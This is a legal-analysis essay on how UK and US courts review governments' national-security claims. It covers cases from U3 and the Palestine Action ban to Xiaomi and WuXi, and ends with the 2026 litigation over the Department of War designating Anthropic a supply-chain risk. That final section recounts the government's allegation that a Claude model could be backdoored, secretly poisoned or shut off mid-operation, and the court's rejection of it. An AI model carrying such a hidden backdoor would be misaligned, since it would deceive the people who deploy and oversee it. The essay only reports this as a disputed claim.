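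The UK Supreme Court's *U3 (AP) (Appellant) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (Respondent)* (2025) concerned a mother of three who lived in Islamic State territory between 2014 and 2017. The Home Secretary took away her citizenship and later refused to let her join her children after they had returned to Britain. She gave evidence that she was not a threat, but the commission dismissed her appeals. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the result on 12 May 2025.

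In *U3 v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, Lord Reed, the court's president, explained why the government does not have to prove each fact behind a security assessment. He borrowed an example from an earlier case about child protection. If air-raid officials in 1940 had received five unconfirmed reports of approaching aircraft, they could not have said that any one report was probably true. But together the reports might have shown a real possibility of a raid, and the officials would have been right to sound the alarm. He applied the same reasoning to intelligence. The minister's decision needed a rational basis in the evidence as a whole, and it would not be irrational merely because the chance that U3 had been in Syria was below 50 per cent.

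This is closer to Lord Hoffmann's view in *Rehman* than to Lord Slynn's, and it makes a security assessment very hard to disprove. A claimant may show that every item of intelligence is doubtful and still lose. But the commission can consider evidence that the minister never saw, and officials must review their assessment in light of it before the government defends the decision. The government does sometimes lose. McCaffrey (2026) reports in *UK opens door to return of paralysed Isis bride in Syria* that in March 2026 the commission found for a second time that ministers had acted unlawfully in the case of a severely disabled mother in a Syrian camp, whom they had refused to let into Britain. MI5 had previously assessed that she was aligned with Islamic State.

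### The ban on Palestine Action

Palestine Action is a group that breaks into and damages the premises of companies it links to Israel's armed forces, especially the arms manufacturer Elbit Systems. On 20 June 2025 it released a video of two people trespassing at RAF Brize Norton, where it claimed to have defaced two military aircraft. The Home Secretary, Yvette Cooper, decided the same day to ban it under the Terrorism Act 2000. Since 5 July 2025 it has been a crime to belong to the group or invite support for it, and police have made more than 3,000 arrests.

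The Act's definition of terrorism includes serious property damage designed to influence the government and advance a political cause. Officials thought only three of the group's 385 actions over five years met the definition. But the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, which assesses threats for the government, predicted more such attacks within a year. Counter-terrorism police advised that ordinary prosecutions dealt with individual activists but left the network intact. The government also had the group's "Underground Manual", which had instructions for forming secret cells and leaving a site undetected.

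Huda Ammori, a co-founder of Palestine Action, won her High Court challenge to the group's ban in *Huda Ammori -v- Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). Keenan and Smith (2026), in *Proscription, Proportion, and Palestine Action*, explain that the judges relied mainly on the Home Secretary's own published policy for deciding which groups to ban. The Home Secretary had been influenced by the extra powers a ban would give the police. The judges thought the policy did not allow this, because the same reason would apply to any group she could ban. They also held that the ban was disproportionate, because the group's terrorist acts were not on a large enough scale.

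In *Ammori v SSHD* (2026), five Court of Appeal judges reversed both rulings on 15 June. They read the policy as allowing the Home Secretary to consider how a ban would help the police. They then assessed proportionality afresh, with the burden on her to justify the ban. They rejected her argument that support for the group fell entirely outside the protection of free speech, and accepted that the ban might frighten many people out of lawful protest. But they gave her a wide margin on whether the aim was important enough, whether a ban would serve it and whether milder measures would be enough. They also gave weight to her view of the public interest when they balanced it against protesters' rights. They thought the High Court had been wrong to allow her only "some latitude" and to count only the acts that met the definition of terrorism.

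Keenan and Smith argue in a second post that this kind of proportionality review is really irrationality review. In their view, the two courts disagreed only about whether it was reasonable to ban a group to make it easier to police. The criticism is persuasive on the risk, because a court that gives special weight to a minister's prediction, and then to her view of its importance, comes close to asking whether she was reasonable. But the Court of Appeal judged the effect on protesters for itself, which a court reviewing only for irrationality would not have done.

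Ammori appealed. The UK Supreme Court heard the case on 4 and 5 November 2026 and reserved its judgment, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026).

### What decides how hard a court looks

The Court of Appeal wrote in *Ammori* that before the Human Rights Act, judges would have thought such a decision unsuitable for scrutiny "at all". That overstates the change, since the Law Lords examined the government's evidence in 1984. But how closely judges look now depends heavily on the right at stake. The detainees in 2004 had lost their liberty, and the judges examined closely whether the emergency required it. The campaigners in *Corner House* had no such right, so they had to show that the Director had exceeded a very wide discretion. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court declined to extend proportionality to cases without a Convention right.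 Both tests can apply to one family, as they did to U3's. She could challenge the loss of her citizenship only on ordinary public-law grounds, but the commission had to decide for itself whether keeping her out was a proportionate interference with her children's family life.

Courts also treat law, fact and prediction differently. Judges decide questions of law themselves, and can often decide questions of fact too, even in a security case. For example, if a person claims that losing British citizenship would leave them stateless, the commission decides from the evidence whether that is true. The minister's view carries the most weight when the dispute is about future danger.

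Governments therefore do better if they can present a factual question as a matter of judgment. The Ministry of Defence tried this in a case about a scheme for relocating Afghans whose work had served Britain's "national security objectives". The claimant had been a logistics officer at a British-funded institution that promoted the rule of law. The Defence Secretary argued that promoting the rule of law in Afghanistan had not been one of those objectives. According to the Administrative Court Blog's *From evaluative assessment to question of fact* (2026), Mr Justice Saini held that the content of the objectives was a question of fact with a "single right answer", so a court could correct the minister's mistake. The Solicitors Journal's *CHD v Secretary of State for Defence* notes that the minister withdrew the refusal of the claimant's application at the last moment, but the judge gave a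 full judgment because the issue could affect other applicants.

Legislation can help either the government or its challengers. The Human Rights Act gave judges the authority to rule against the government in 2004, even though Parliament had also approved the detention power. Al-Haq had no comparable statute for most of its treaty arguments. But in *U3* Lord Reed treated Parliament's choice to entrust the decision to the Home Secretary as a reason for judicial restraint. A statute that gives a minister broad discretion over security may therefore leave judges with less to enforce than if there were no statute, because the minister would then have to find the power elsewhere.

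### The case for restraint

In the 2004 detention case, the Attorney General made an argument from democracy like Lord Hoffmann's in *Rehman*, contrasting democratic institutions with the courts. Lord Bingham rejected that contrast, saying that independent judges are part of a democracy and that Parliament had expressly told them to decide whether ministers were respecting human rights.

The democratic argument for deference also depends on how much Parliament can find out. Amnesty and Liberty argued in *Ammori* that the Home Secretary deserved little deference because MPs and peers had barely scrutinised the ban, which they had to vote on together with bans on two other groups. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the amount of debate in Parliament does not change how much a minister knows about security. That is true, but if ministers also deserve deference because they answer to Parliament,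 they should get less of it when Parliament has had little chance to question them.

The government's superior knowledge is the better argument. Lord Reed said in *U3* that serving intelligence officers can judge things a court cannot, such as whether an informant has been reliable before or whether a target suspects a listening device. He thought even the former intelligence staff who sit on the commission were less well placed, because they no longer work with the sources. He also stressed that a mistake could be catastrophic, citing the attacks on the Bataclan theatre in Paris and the Manchester Arena.

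But this expertise covers only part of what a court has to decide. Knowing how far to trust an informant does not help anyone decide whether it is fair to detain foreigners and leave equally dangerous citizens free. The Court of Appeal accepted in *Ammori* that the Home Secretary has no special expertise about how a ban affects the people subject to it. Precautionary decisions can also wrongly take away someone's citizenship or liberty if the intelligence is wrong, and the secrecy of the evidence makes the mistake less likely to be discovered.

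## How do American courts review an executive's security claim?

An American president's power comes from the Constitution or from Acts of Congress, not from a royal prerogative, so a claimant can ask a court which of the two authorised a decision. Since 1946 the Administrative Procedure Act has also required federal judges to set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary, lacks adequate evidence or exceeds the agency's powers. The Act covers decisions by the Department of Defense, now also known as the Department of War, but not the president's own.

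### What Congress has allowed

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, and the defence secretary swore that a stoppage would endanger the troops. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no power to seize the mills, because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it. The majority did not have to reject the defence secretary's claim to reach that conclusion.

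Lawyers remember the case mainly for Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorted presidential actions into three categories according to what Congress had done. A president who acts with Congress's authority is in the strongest position. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president must rely on the Constitution alone. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend on circumstances. A president who acts against the will of Congress is in the weakest position, and Jackson put the steel seizure in this category because Congress had set other procedures for seizing property. The Constitution gives the president no general emergency power, and Jackson thought its framers had probably suspected that such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

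The Supreme Court took a similar approach to tariffs in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Donald Trump had declared national emergencies, one of them over fentanyl smuggling, and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to tax imports. The Act allows a president to "regulate" imports in an emergency but does not mention tariffs, and the Court held, six to three, that it does not authorise them. The decision defeated two sets of tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). The National Agricultural Law Center notes that Justices Thomas and Alito joined Justice Kavanaugh's dissent.

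The challengers did not have to prove that the fentanyl emergency was false, because even a real emergency could not add a power that Congress had left out of the Act. British judges treat the extent of a prerogative power similarly. But this argument does little to help a claimant when Congress has given the executive a broad power in clear words.

### Where judges hold back

Thomas Egan lost his job at an American submarine base after the Navy denied him a security clearance, partly because of past criminal convictions. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears civil servants' appeals could not review the merits of that denial. It reasoned that a clearance is a prediction about how someone will behave, and that nobody has a right to one. The board could still check whether the Navy had actually denied the clearance and whether it could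 have moved Egan to another job. The Court also said that judges are reluctant to intrude on security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Government lawyers often cite *Egan* in disputes that don't involve clearances, and tend to give less attention to that qualification.

The political question doctrine is the American version of non-justiciability. In August 1998, American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that President Bill Clinton linked to Osama bin Laden and chemical weapons. The owners denied the link and sued. In *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries v. United States* (2010), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to hear the claims because it would have had to decide whether the attack was justified. It said courts could still decide purely legal questions, such as whether the government had the authority to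 act. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, agreed that the owners should lose but did not think their case raised a political question. He worried that if judges used the doctrine in cases about statutes, presidents could ignore limits that Congress had enacted.

*Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) concerned a proclamation restricting entry to the United States from several countries, most with Muslim majorities. As a candidate, Trump had called for "a total and complete shutdown of Muslims entering the United States". The Supreme Court upheld the restrictions five to four. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* explains that the majority assumed it could look beyond the proclamation's text, but asked only whether the policy was plausibly related to its stated purpose. The majority relied partly on an earlier worldwide review by government agencies.

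The American test was weaker on this point than the one in the GCHQ case. Lord Fraser required evidence that security was in fact the minister's reason, whereas the majority in *Hawaii* required only that security could plausibly explain the policy. A president with a bad motive could pass that test if officials had produced a plausible security reason. The case concerned the admission of foreigners, where American courts have long been especially deferential, so it does not necessarily require judges to treat a domestic company the same way.

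Judges also defer to Congress when it makes predictions about security. A 2024 law banned distributing or maintaining the video app TikTok in the United States unless its American operation was separated from Chinese control. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court voted to uphold the law against a free speech challenge, according to SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which resembles proportionality but is less demanding. As the First Amendment Encyclopedia explains, the law had to serve a substantial government interest without burdening much more speech than necessary, but it did not have to be the mildest measure available.

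The ABA Journal reports that the Court gave "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress" about what China might do with Americans' data, such as blackmailing federal employees. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to use the app for spying. The justices replied that the government did not have to show that China had already done so, as long as the fear was a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. Three days after the ruling, Trump returned to office and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. His order makes the danger look less urgent than the government had told the Court, though it does not show that Congress was wrong. The case also gives weaker support for deferring to a president who acts alone, since the prediction came from Congress.

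### The right to see the unclassified evidence

A security statute may give an official so much discretion that a court has no standard by which to judge the decision. The CIA's director could dismiss any employee whenever he thought it "necessary or advisable in the interests of the United States". The agency dismissed a technician under this power after he told it that he was gay. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that he could not challenge the dismissal under the Administrative Procedure Act, but could still argue that it violated his constitutional rights. The Court said that Congress would have to speak very clearly to bar such constitutional claims, and doubted whether the Constitution would allow Congress to bar them.

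Courts can help people even in disputes over security clearances. Just Security describes how a district judge, Amir Ali, ordered the government to restore the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers, after concluding that it had removed the clearance in retaliation for his work. Ali did not have to decide whether Zaid could be trusted with secrets, a judgment that *Egan* leaves to the executive.

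The Constitution also forbids the government to take away liberty or property without due process of law, meaning a fair procedure. Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, had bought four businesses that were developing wind farms in Oregon. For security reasons, President Barack Obama ordered Ralls to sell them, advised by a committee of officials that screens foreign investments. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but Crowell & Moring's *Appeals Court Finds Foreign Investor Due More Process Than CFIUS Provided* (2014) explains that Ralls could still challenge the process behind it. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to respond. The ruling resembles the British judges' narrow reading of ouster clauses, although Ralls won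 only a fairer procedure and the president could have made the same decision again.

In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit applied *Ralls* in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*. The department had put Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, on its list of "Chinese military companies", which cannot get certain federal contracts and grants. Judge Garcia wrote that the department should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence before listing it. The department replied that a company with advance notice might hide its ties to the Chinese state. Garcia accepted that this risk could justify delaying notice in some cases, but the government had to show the risk specifically. Hesai was publicly traded and had already been on the list for months, so it was hard to see what another warning would have led it to hide. The court nevertheless left Hesai on the list while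 the department corrected the procedure.

Four days earlier, the drone manufacturer DJI had lost a similar argument in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), also written by Garcia. DJI argued that the listing had largely shut it out of its business, but this was hard to believe because it still led the market. It did not argue on appeal that the listing automatically barred it from government contracts, the argument that worked for Hesai.

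### A phone maker and a two-page memo

On 14 January 2021, six days before the end of Trump's first term, the Department of Defense listed Xiaomi, then the world's third-largest smartphone manufacturer, as a "Communist Chinese military company". The listing would have barred Americans from buying Xiaomi's shares and forced those who already owned shares to sell. The department gave no explanation at the time. After Xiaomi sued, the government filed the two-page document behind the decision.

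The memo relied on two facts from Xiaomi's annual report. The company planned to invest in 5G networks and artificial intelligence, which the department considered essential to modern military operations. Its chief executive, Lei Jun, had also received an award as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics" from a ministry that the department said helped direct civilian technology to the military. The memo then stated that Xiaomi met the legal criteria.

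In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that he owed the department extra deference because the case involved national security, but he still found its decision probably unlawful. The statute covered a company if an entity affiliated with China's defence industry owned or controlled it. The department's memo misquoted the statute and treated any affiliation with that industry as enough. The memo also never explained how the two facts it cited led to its conclusion.

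Contreras then considered what "affiliated" meant. The government proposed a definition that could cover companies with a "common purpose". He adopted a narrower one, under which one company must effectively control the other or both must be under common control. He noted that the department's own regulations used a very similar definition. Xiaomi did not fit the definition he adopted.

The facts also gave the government little support. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received Lei's award since 2004, including the makers of infant formula and a well-known chili sauce. Xiaomi's competitors also sold phones with 5G and AI features, and a manufacturer that refused to develop them would soon have been unable to compete. Contreras worried that the government's reasoning would cover any Chinese company whose technology had a military use, and perhaps American companies with Chinese subsidiaries.

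At the hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that he could not identify any transfer of technology from Xiaomi to the Chinese state. Contreras also noted that the department had not used its power to list companies for almost twenty years. He was therefore "somewhat skeptical" that weighty security interests were at stake, and he suspended the restrictions on 12 March 2021. The ruling was preliminary, but JD Supra reports that the government later agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list.

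Luokung, a Chinese data-processing company on the same list, brought its case before the same judge. It alleged that the department had listed it under the wrong name and corrected the mistake only after the company sued, according to Willkie's *Luokung amends complaint to further challenge US sanctions* (2021). Contreras halted that designation too and again rejected the government's broad reading of the law in *Luokung Technology Corp. v. Dept. of Defense* (2021). Luokung dropped its case in June after a new executive order allowed Americans to buy its shares, according to Law360's *Luokung Technology Corp. et al v. U.S. Department of Defense et al* (2021).

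Both companies won because the department's evidence did not support its conclusion under the law as Contreras read it. They did not have to persuade him that China's military was harmless. Congress can change that law, and the law behind the current list defines "affiliated with" as "in close formal or informal association", which is much closer to the definition the government wanted in 2021.

### Longer files and the same mistakes

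Even under the broader definition, the department lost in August 2026 to WuXi AppTec, which tests and manufactures drugs for pharmaceutical firms. This time the department had a report with three separate grounds for the listing. In *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called its review "extremely deferential" but still found that all three grounds rested on misreadings.

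The report said a fund linked to a Chinese state-owned aviation company held 5.32 per cent of WuXi. Its source said WuXi shares made up 5.32 per cent of the fund, and by WuXi's calculation the fund owned about 0.001 per cent of WuXi. The report also said WuXi had received official approval for studies with universities and a hospital tied to China's military establishment. But the approvals had gone to other organisations, many of them Western drug companies, and WuXi appeared only as an outside laboratory. The University of Michigan had a more direct role in one of the studies than WuXi did. The judge did not decide whether WuXi's real connections might be enough, because the department had never considered that question.

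American judges will not normally uphold an agency's decision for a reason the agency did not give at the time. In DJI's case, the department had blacked out its whole explanation of how the company contributed to China's defence industry. The district court upheld the finding based on the government lawyers' arguments and other parts of the report. The D.C. Circuit reversed that part of the ruling because nobody outside the government could tell whether those were the department's reasons. It sent the issue back to the district court, which could read the classified version.

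But the same ruling shows how little evidence can be enough. The department had found that DJI received Chinese state aid, based on a news article reporting that China had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 technology centres and that such centres enjoyed subsidies and tax breaks. DJI said it had never received any money through the scheme. The judges gave the department's inference "substantial deference" and found it reasonable. A careful official could probably have written a report on Xiaomi that survived this kind of review, at least under the newer law.

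### When the stated reason is false

Courts face a harder problem when the record is in order but the stated reason is false. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, wanted to add a citizenship question to the census. He said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that he had decided to add the question much earlier, and that his staff had then looked for a department willing to request it. The Supreme Court's majority wrote that judges are "not required to exhibit a naivete from which ordinary citizens are free". By five to four, the Court held that Ross's reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back.

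That sentence is hard to reconcile with *Trump v. Hawaii*, which the Court had decided a year earlier. The census case did not involve national security, so neither decision settles what a judge should do when an agency gives a security reason that its own records contradict. The question became pressing in 2026 in the litigation between Anthropic and the Department of War.

Just Security proposes that judges should first ask whether the government has made an operational decision or imposed a legal penalty. Judges would defer substantially to a department that stops using a product in its own military systems. If the department also penalised the supplier, they would ask whether the penalty fits the danger that the statute addresses and whether the record supports the stated reason. The proposal is sensible, because an official's expertise in which software is safe for a submarine does not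 extend to whether the stated reason for a penalty is honest. But the line will be hard to draw, since losing a large government contract can hurt a company as much as a formal penalty.

Justice Clarence Thomas objected in the census case that an administration's opponents can always accuse it of bad faith. That is a good reason for judges to require strong evidence of pretext before investigating an official's motives, but it does not justify ignoring such evidence once it is in the record.

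### Is thin review worth having?

Chesney (2009), in *National Security Fact Deference*, complained that judges often defer to the government on disputed facts with clichés instead of reasons. He distinguished the claim that the government has better information than a court from the claim that it has more expertise, and argued that a judge should require the government to show that it "actually and reliably exploited such advantages". WuXi's case shows why. The Department of Defense presumably knows more about Chinese investment funds than a judge does, but in its report it misread a web page that the judge could read for himself.

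Sometimes the government's own experts disagree with its claim. Just Security notes that when the Trump administration used an eighteenth-century wartime statute to deport alleged members of a Venezuelan gang, an American intelligence assessment had concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang. On Chesney's approach, a court has little reason to defer to a factual claim that the executive's specialists have rejected. He also thought courts should protect secrets through other rules, not by deferring to the executive on the facts. One such rule is the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court recognised in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953).

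In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), the legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus distinguished legal black holes, where no law constrains the government, from grey holes, where the legal constraints are so weak that the government can do almost as it pleases. He thought grey holes were worse because everyone can see when a government acts outside the law, but a judge who barely examines a decision before approving it makes it look lawful.

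Vermeule (2009), in *Our Schmittian Administrative Law*, replied that American law contains both kinds of hole and always will. The title refers to Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who argued that law cannot specify in advance what a government may do in an emergency. Some of the black holes are exceptions written into the Administrative Procedure Act, such as the one for military authority used in the field in wartime. The grey holes come from flexible words such as "reasonable", which judges can apply more leniently in a crisis. Vermeule called the hope of eliminating these holes "utopian", because legislators cannot foresee every emergency and judges will not want to obstruct an executive that knows more than they do during one.

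In *Regulatory Pluralism*, Epstein (2023) tested Vermeule's hypothesis that lower courts became more deferential to the government in administrative cases after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He reports no evidence that they did. This counts against the hypothesis, but not decisively, because people who expect to lose may bring only their strongest cases. The government's success rate could then stay the same even if judges had become more deferential.

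The decisions on Chinese companies suggest that even very deferential review can constrain the government. Under a standard that sounds like a grey hole, judges found that the government had misquoted a statute, misread a percentage and given a reason that nobody outside the government could read. Officials who expect a judge to see their file also have a reason to check it first. Lawfare similarly argues that requiring factual and legal support for security claims often leads to wiser decisions and makes the public more willing to accept them.

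Dyzenhaus's objection is much stronger against *Trump v. Hawaii*, where the Supreme Court required only a plausible reason from the government and accepted the one it gave. Thin review also does not help people who never get into court. Xiaomi and WuXi knew that the government had listed them and could show how the listing had harmed them, but people who only suspected secret surveillance could not establish standing in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013).

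## How did two American courts judge the security claim against Anthropic?

Anthropic is an American frontier AI developer that trains the Claude language models. In March 2026 the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and the company challenged the designations in two courts. A federal judge in California struck down one designation in August, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The D.C. Circuit upheld the other in September by two votes to one.

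### Two limits on the use of Claude

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the Northern District of California, sets out a mostly undisputed history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Department of War gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The department's staff used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, on looser terms than commercial customers. The terms allowed them to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

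In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. For three months its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for combat without human supervision, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

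The argument also became public. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and newspapers reported on the negotiations.

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly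 on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" in a social media post that ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Departments that relied on Claude had six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and directed his department to designate it. He added that no business dealing with the American military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even if it was unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designations on 3 March, and a letter reached the company the next day. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. The company estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 if they took full effect.

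### The two procurement statutes

Hegseth used 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the department's national security systems, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 Act that covers information technology across federal agencies. According to Lawfare, Congress passed the older law after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into the department's classified networks. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) sets out the terms of the newer law. Although the laws differ in other ways, both require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

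| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise "manipulate" |
| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none | Required first, unless an urgent security interest justifies a delay |
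| Review by courts | None if the government limits disclosure of its decision | Only in the D.C. Circuit, on a petition filed within 60 days |

Lawfare argued early in the dispute that the ban on review in § 3252 might protect only the government's decision to withhold information, not the designation itself. The ban mattered little in the end, because the government filed its whole record on the California court's public docket. Anthropic sued in both California and the D.C. Circuit on 9 March. Its California case also covered the announcements by Trump and Hegseth, so Lin had considerably more government conduct to review than the D.C. Circuit did.

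### The four-page memo

Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and gave her final judgment on 27 August, after the government produced its record. The case for the designation rested on a four-page memo by Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic. He dated it 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the designation.

Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. He wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations. Anthropic had insisted on limits beyond those in the law and had asked for a role in approving operational decisions. It had then become "increasingly hostile" in the press, and had questioned the use of its technology during a military operation.

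Anthropic answered the technical part with sworn evidence that the government did not rebut. Once the department has installed a Claude model, the company cannot access, change or shut down the model, or see what users type. To update the model, the company has to train a replacement rather than send out a patch, and the department and outside cloud companies test the replacement before anyone uses it.

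The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic might well alter or shut off Claude during an operation. His second declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, government lawyers wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and that they feared a future model which Anthropic had secretly "poisoned" before delivery. They conceded that Anthropic's technology was no more dangerous than any other company's opaque AI model. That left the department's distrust of Anthropic as the only thing distinguishing it from its competitors.

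Lin held that this kind of distrust did not meet the definition in § 3252. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts by hostile parties, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly and put them in a contract. The department argued that it had special expertise in predicting supply-chain risks. Lin replied that even with the greatest deference, she could find no articulable reason to suspect that Anthropic would commit sabotage. If a supplier became an adversary by being stubborn or asking awkward questions, the statute would not limit the secretary at all.

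The reading seems right for a law that uses the word "adversary", but it leaves out something the department could reasonably worry about. Michael explained that the "approval role" referred to a December meeting where Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them for permission to make an exception to a limit. A commander would not want to call a supplier in a crisis. This is an objection to contract terms, though, and the department could address it by buying a different model.

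Lin also found that the department had skipped steps meant to catch mistakes. Its own rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael. Hegseth declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered any. His letters to Congress also left out the discussion of those measures that the statute requires. The government called these errors harmless, but Lin disagreed because Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information and nobody could know what Congress would have done with a proper explanation.

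### Conduct that did not match the fear

The government's behaviour conflicted with the memo. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, he had called the company an unacceptable threat to national security. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. According to news reports cited in the order, the National Security Agency had begun using it.

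Lin also relied on Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security and not a danger to it. This is her weakest example, because a supplier can be both indispensable and unreliable, and an unreliable supplier is most dangerous when an army cannot do without it. Michael's email is much harder to reconcile with the security claim, because if he believed that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a model, a signed contract would not have made the company safe.

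If the government's real fear was secret tampering, Anthropic could not have removed that fear by accepting the "all lawful uses" clause, so its refusal of the clause does not explain the designation. If the government objected to the limits themselves, accepting the clause would have resolved the objection, but writing limits openly into a contract is not sabotage.

Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. She relied on the census case, *Department of Commerce v. New York*, and applied its rule against contrived reasons to a decision that the government defended on security grounds. The speed of the process supported her conclusion. Hegseth had announced his conclusion on a Friday, and all but one of the government's supporting documents dated from the following week or came from the litigation. The exception, a contractor's report of 26 February, gave no evidence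 of the claimed risks. The government also cited an angry internal message by Amodei that had leaked to the press. But the government's index dated the article about the message to 4 March, the day after the designation, so Hegseth could hardly have relied on it.

### Retaliation and the burden of proof

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people for speaking on public matters. A claimant has to show that protected speech was a substantial reason for the government's action, and that the action would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. The government must then prove that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not just that it could have.

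Anthropic had unusually direct evidence that its public statements had been held against it. Michael had cited the company's behaviour "through the press" as a reason for the increased risk, and Hegseth had complained of its "sanctimonious rhetoric". The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without any public comment. It pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without any such consequence, and that the department had kept negotiating after he spoke publicly.

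Lin did not think this met the burden. The two limits had been in place for two years while the department cleared the company for secret work and praised its product. She found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record until the disagreement had reached the newspapers. The continued negotiations suggested to her that officials were willing to make a deal with Anthropic quietly after punishing it in public.

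The government has more freedom when it acts as a customer or employer than when it regulates the public, and in those roles courts weigh its interests against the speaker's. Lin held that this more lenient test did not apply, because barring private companies from trading with Anthropic went far beyond choosing a supplier. She added that the government would have failed the test anyway, since a permanent ban covering agencies with no security role could not be a response to the risk of a poisoned military model. At the hearing she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

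Lin's ruling on due process followed the D.C. Circuit's decision nine days earlier about Hesai, the Chinese sensor maker. The government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work, so it owed the company notice and a chance to respond beforehand unless it could show real urgency, which it did not. Lin thought notice would have been useful because Anthropic could quickly have corrected the mistake about backdoors.

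### What the California judgment changed

Lin set aside the § 3252 designation and Hegseth's order to military contractors, and granted an injunction to stop agencies from carrying out the measures. The government had admitted that no statute authorised the order to contractors but had never withdrawn it.

Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its argument that Trump lacked any power to order agencies to stop using its products, because the company had done little more than mention some procurement laws in passing. The same kind of argument had defeated President Truman in the steel case. Anthropic also lost one of its claims against five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Commerce, because the record did not show that they had made final decisions.

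The judgment leaves the Department of War free to stop using Claude, choose another supplier and end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. Lin objected to the measures that went beyond this, and to the official labeling of Anthropic as an adversary.

### The D.C. Circuit upholds the exclusion

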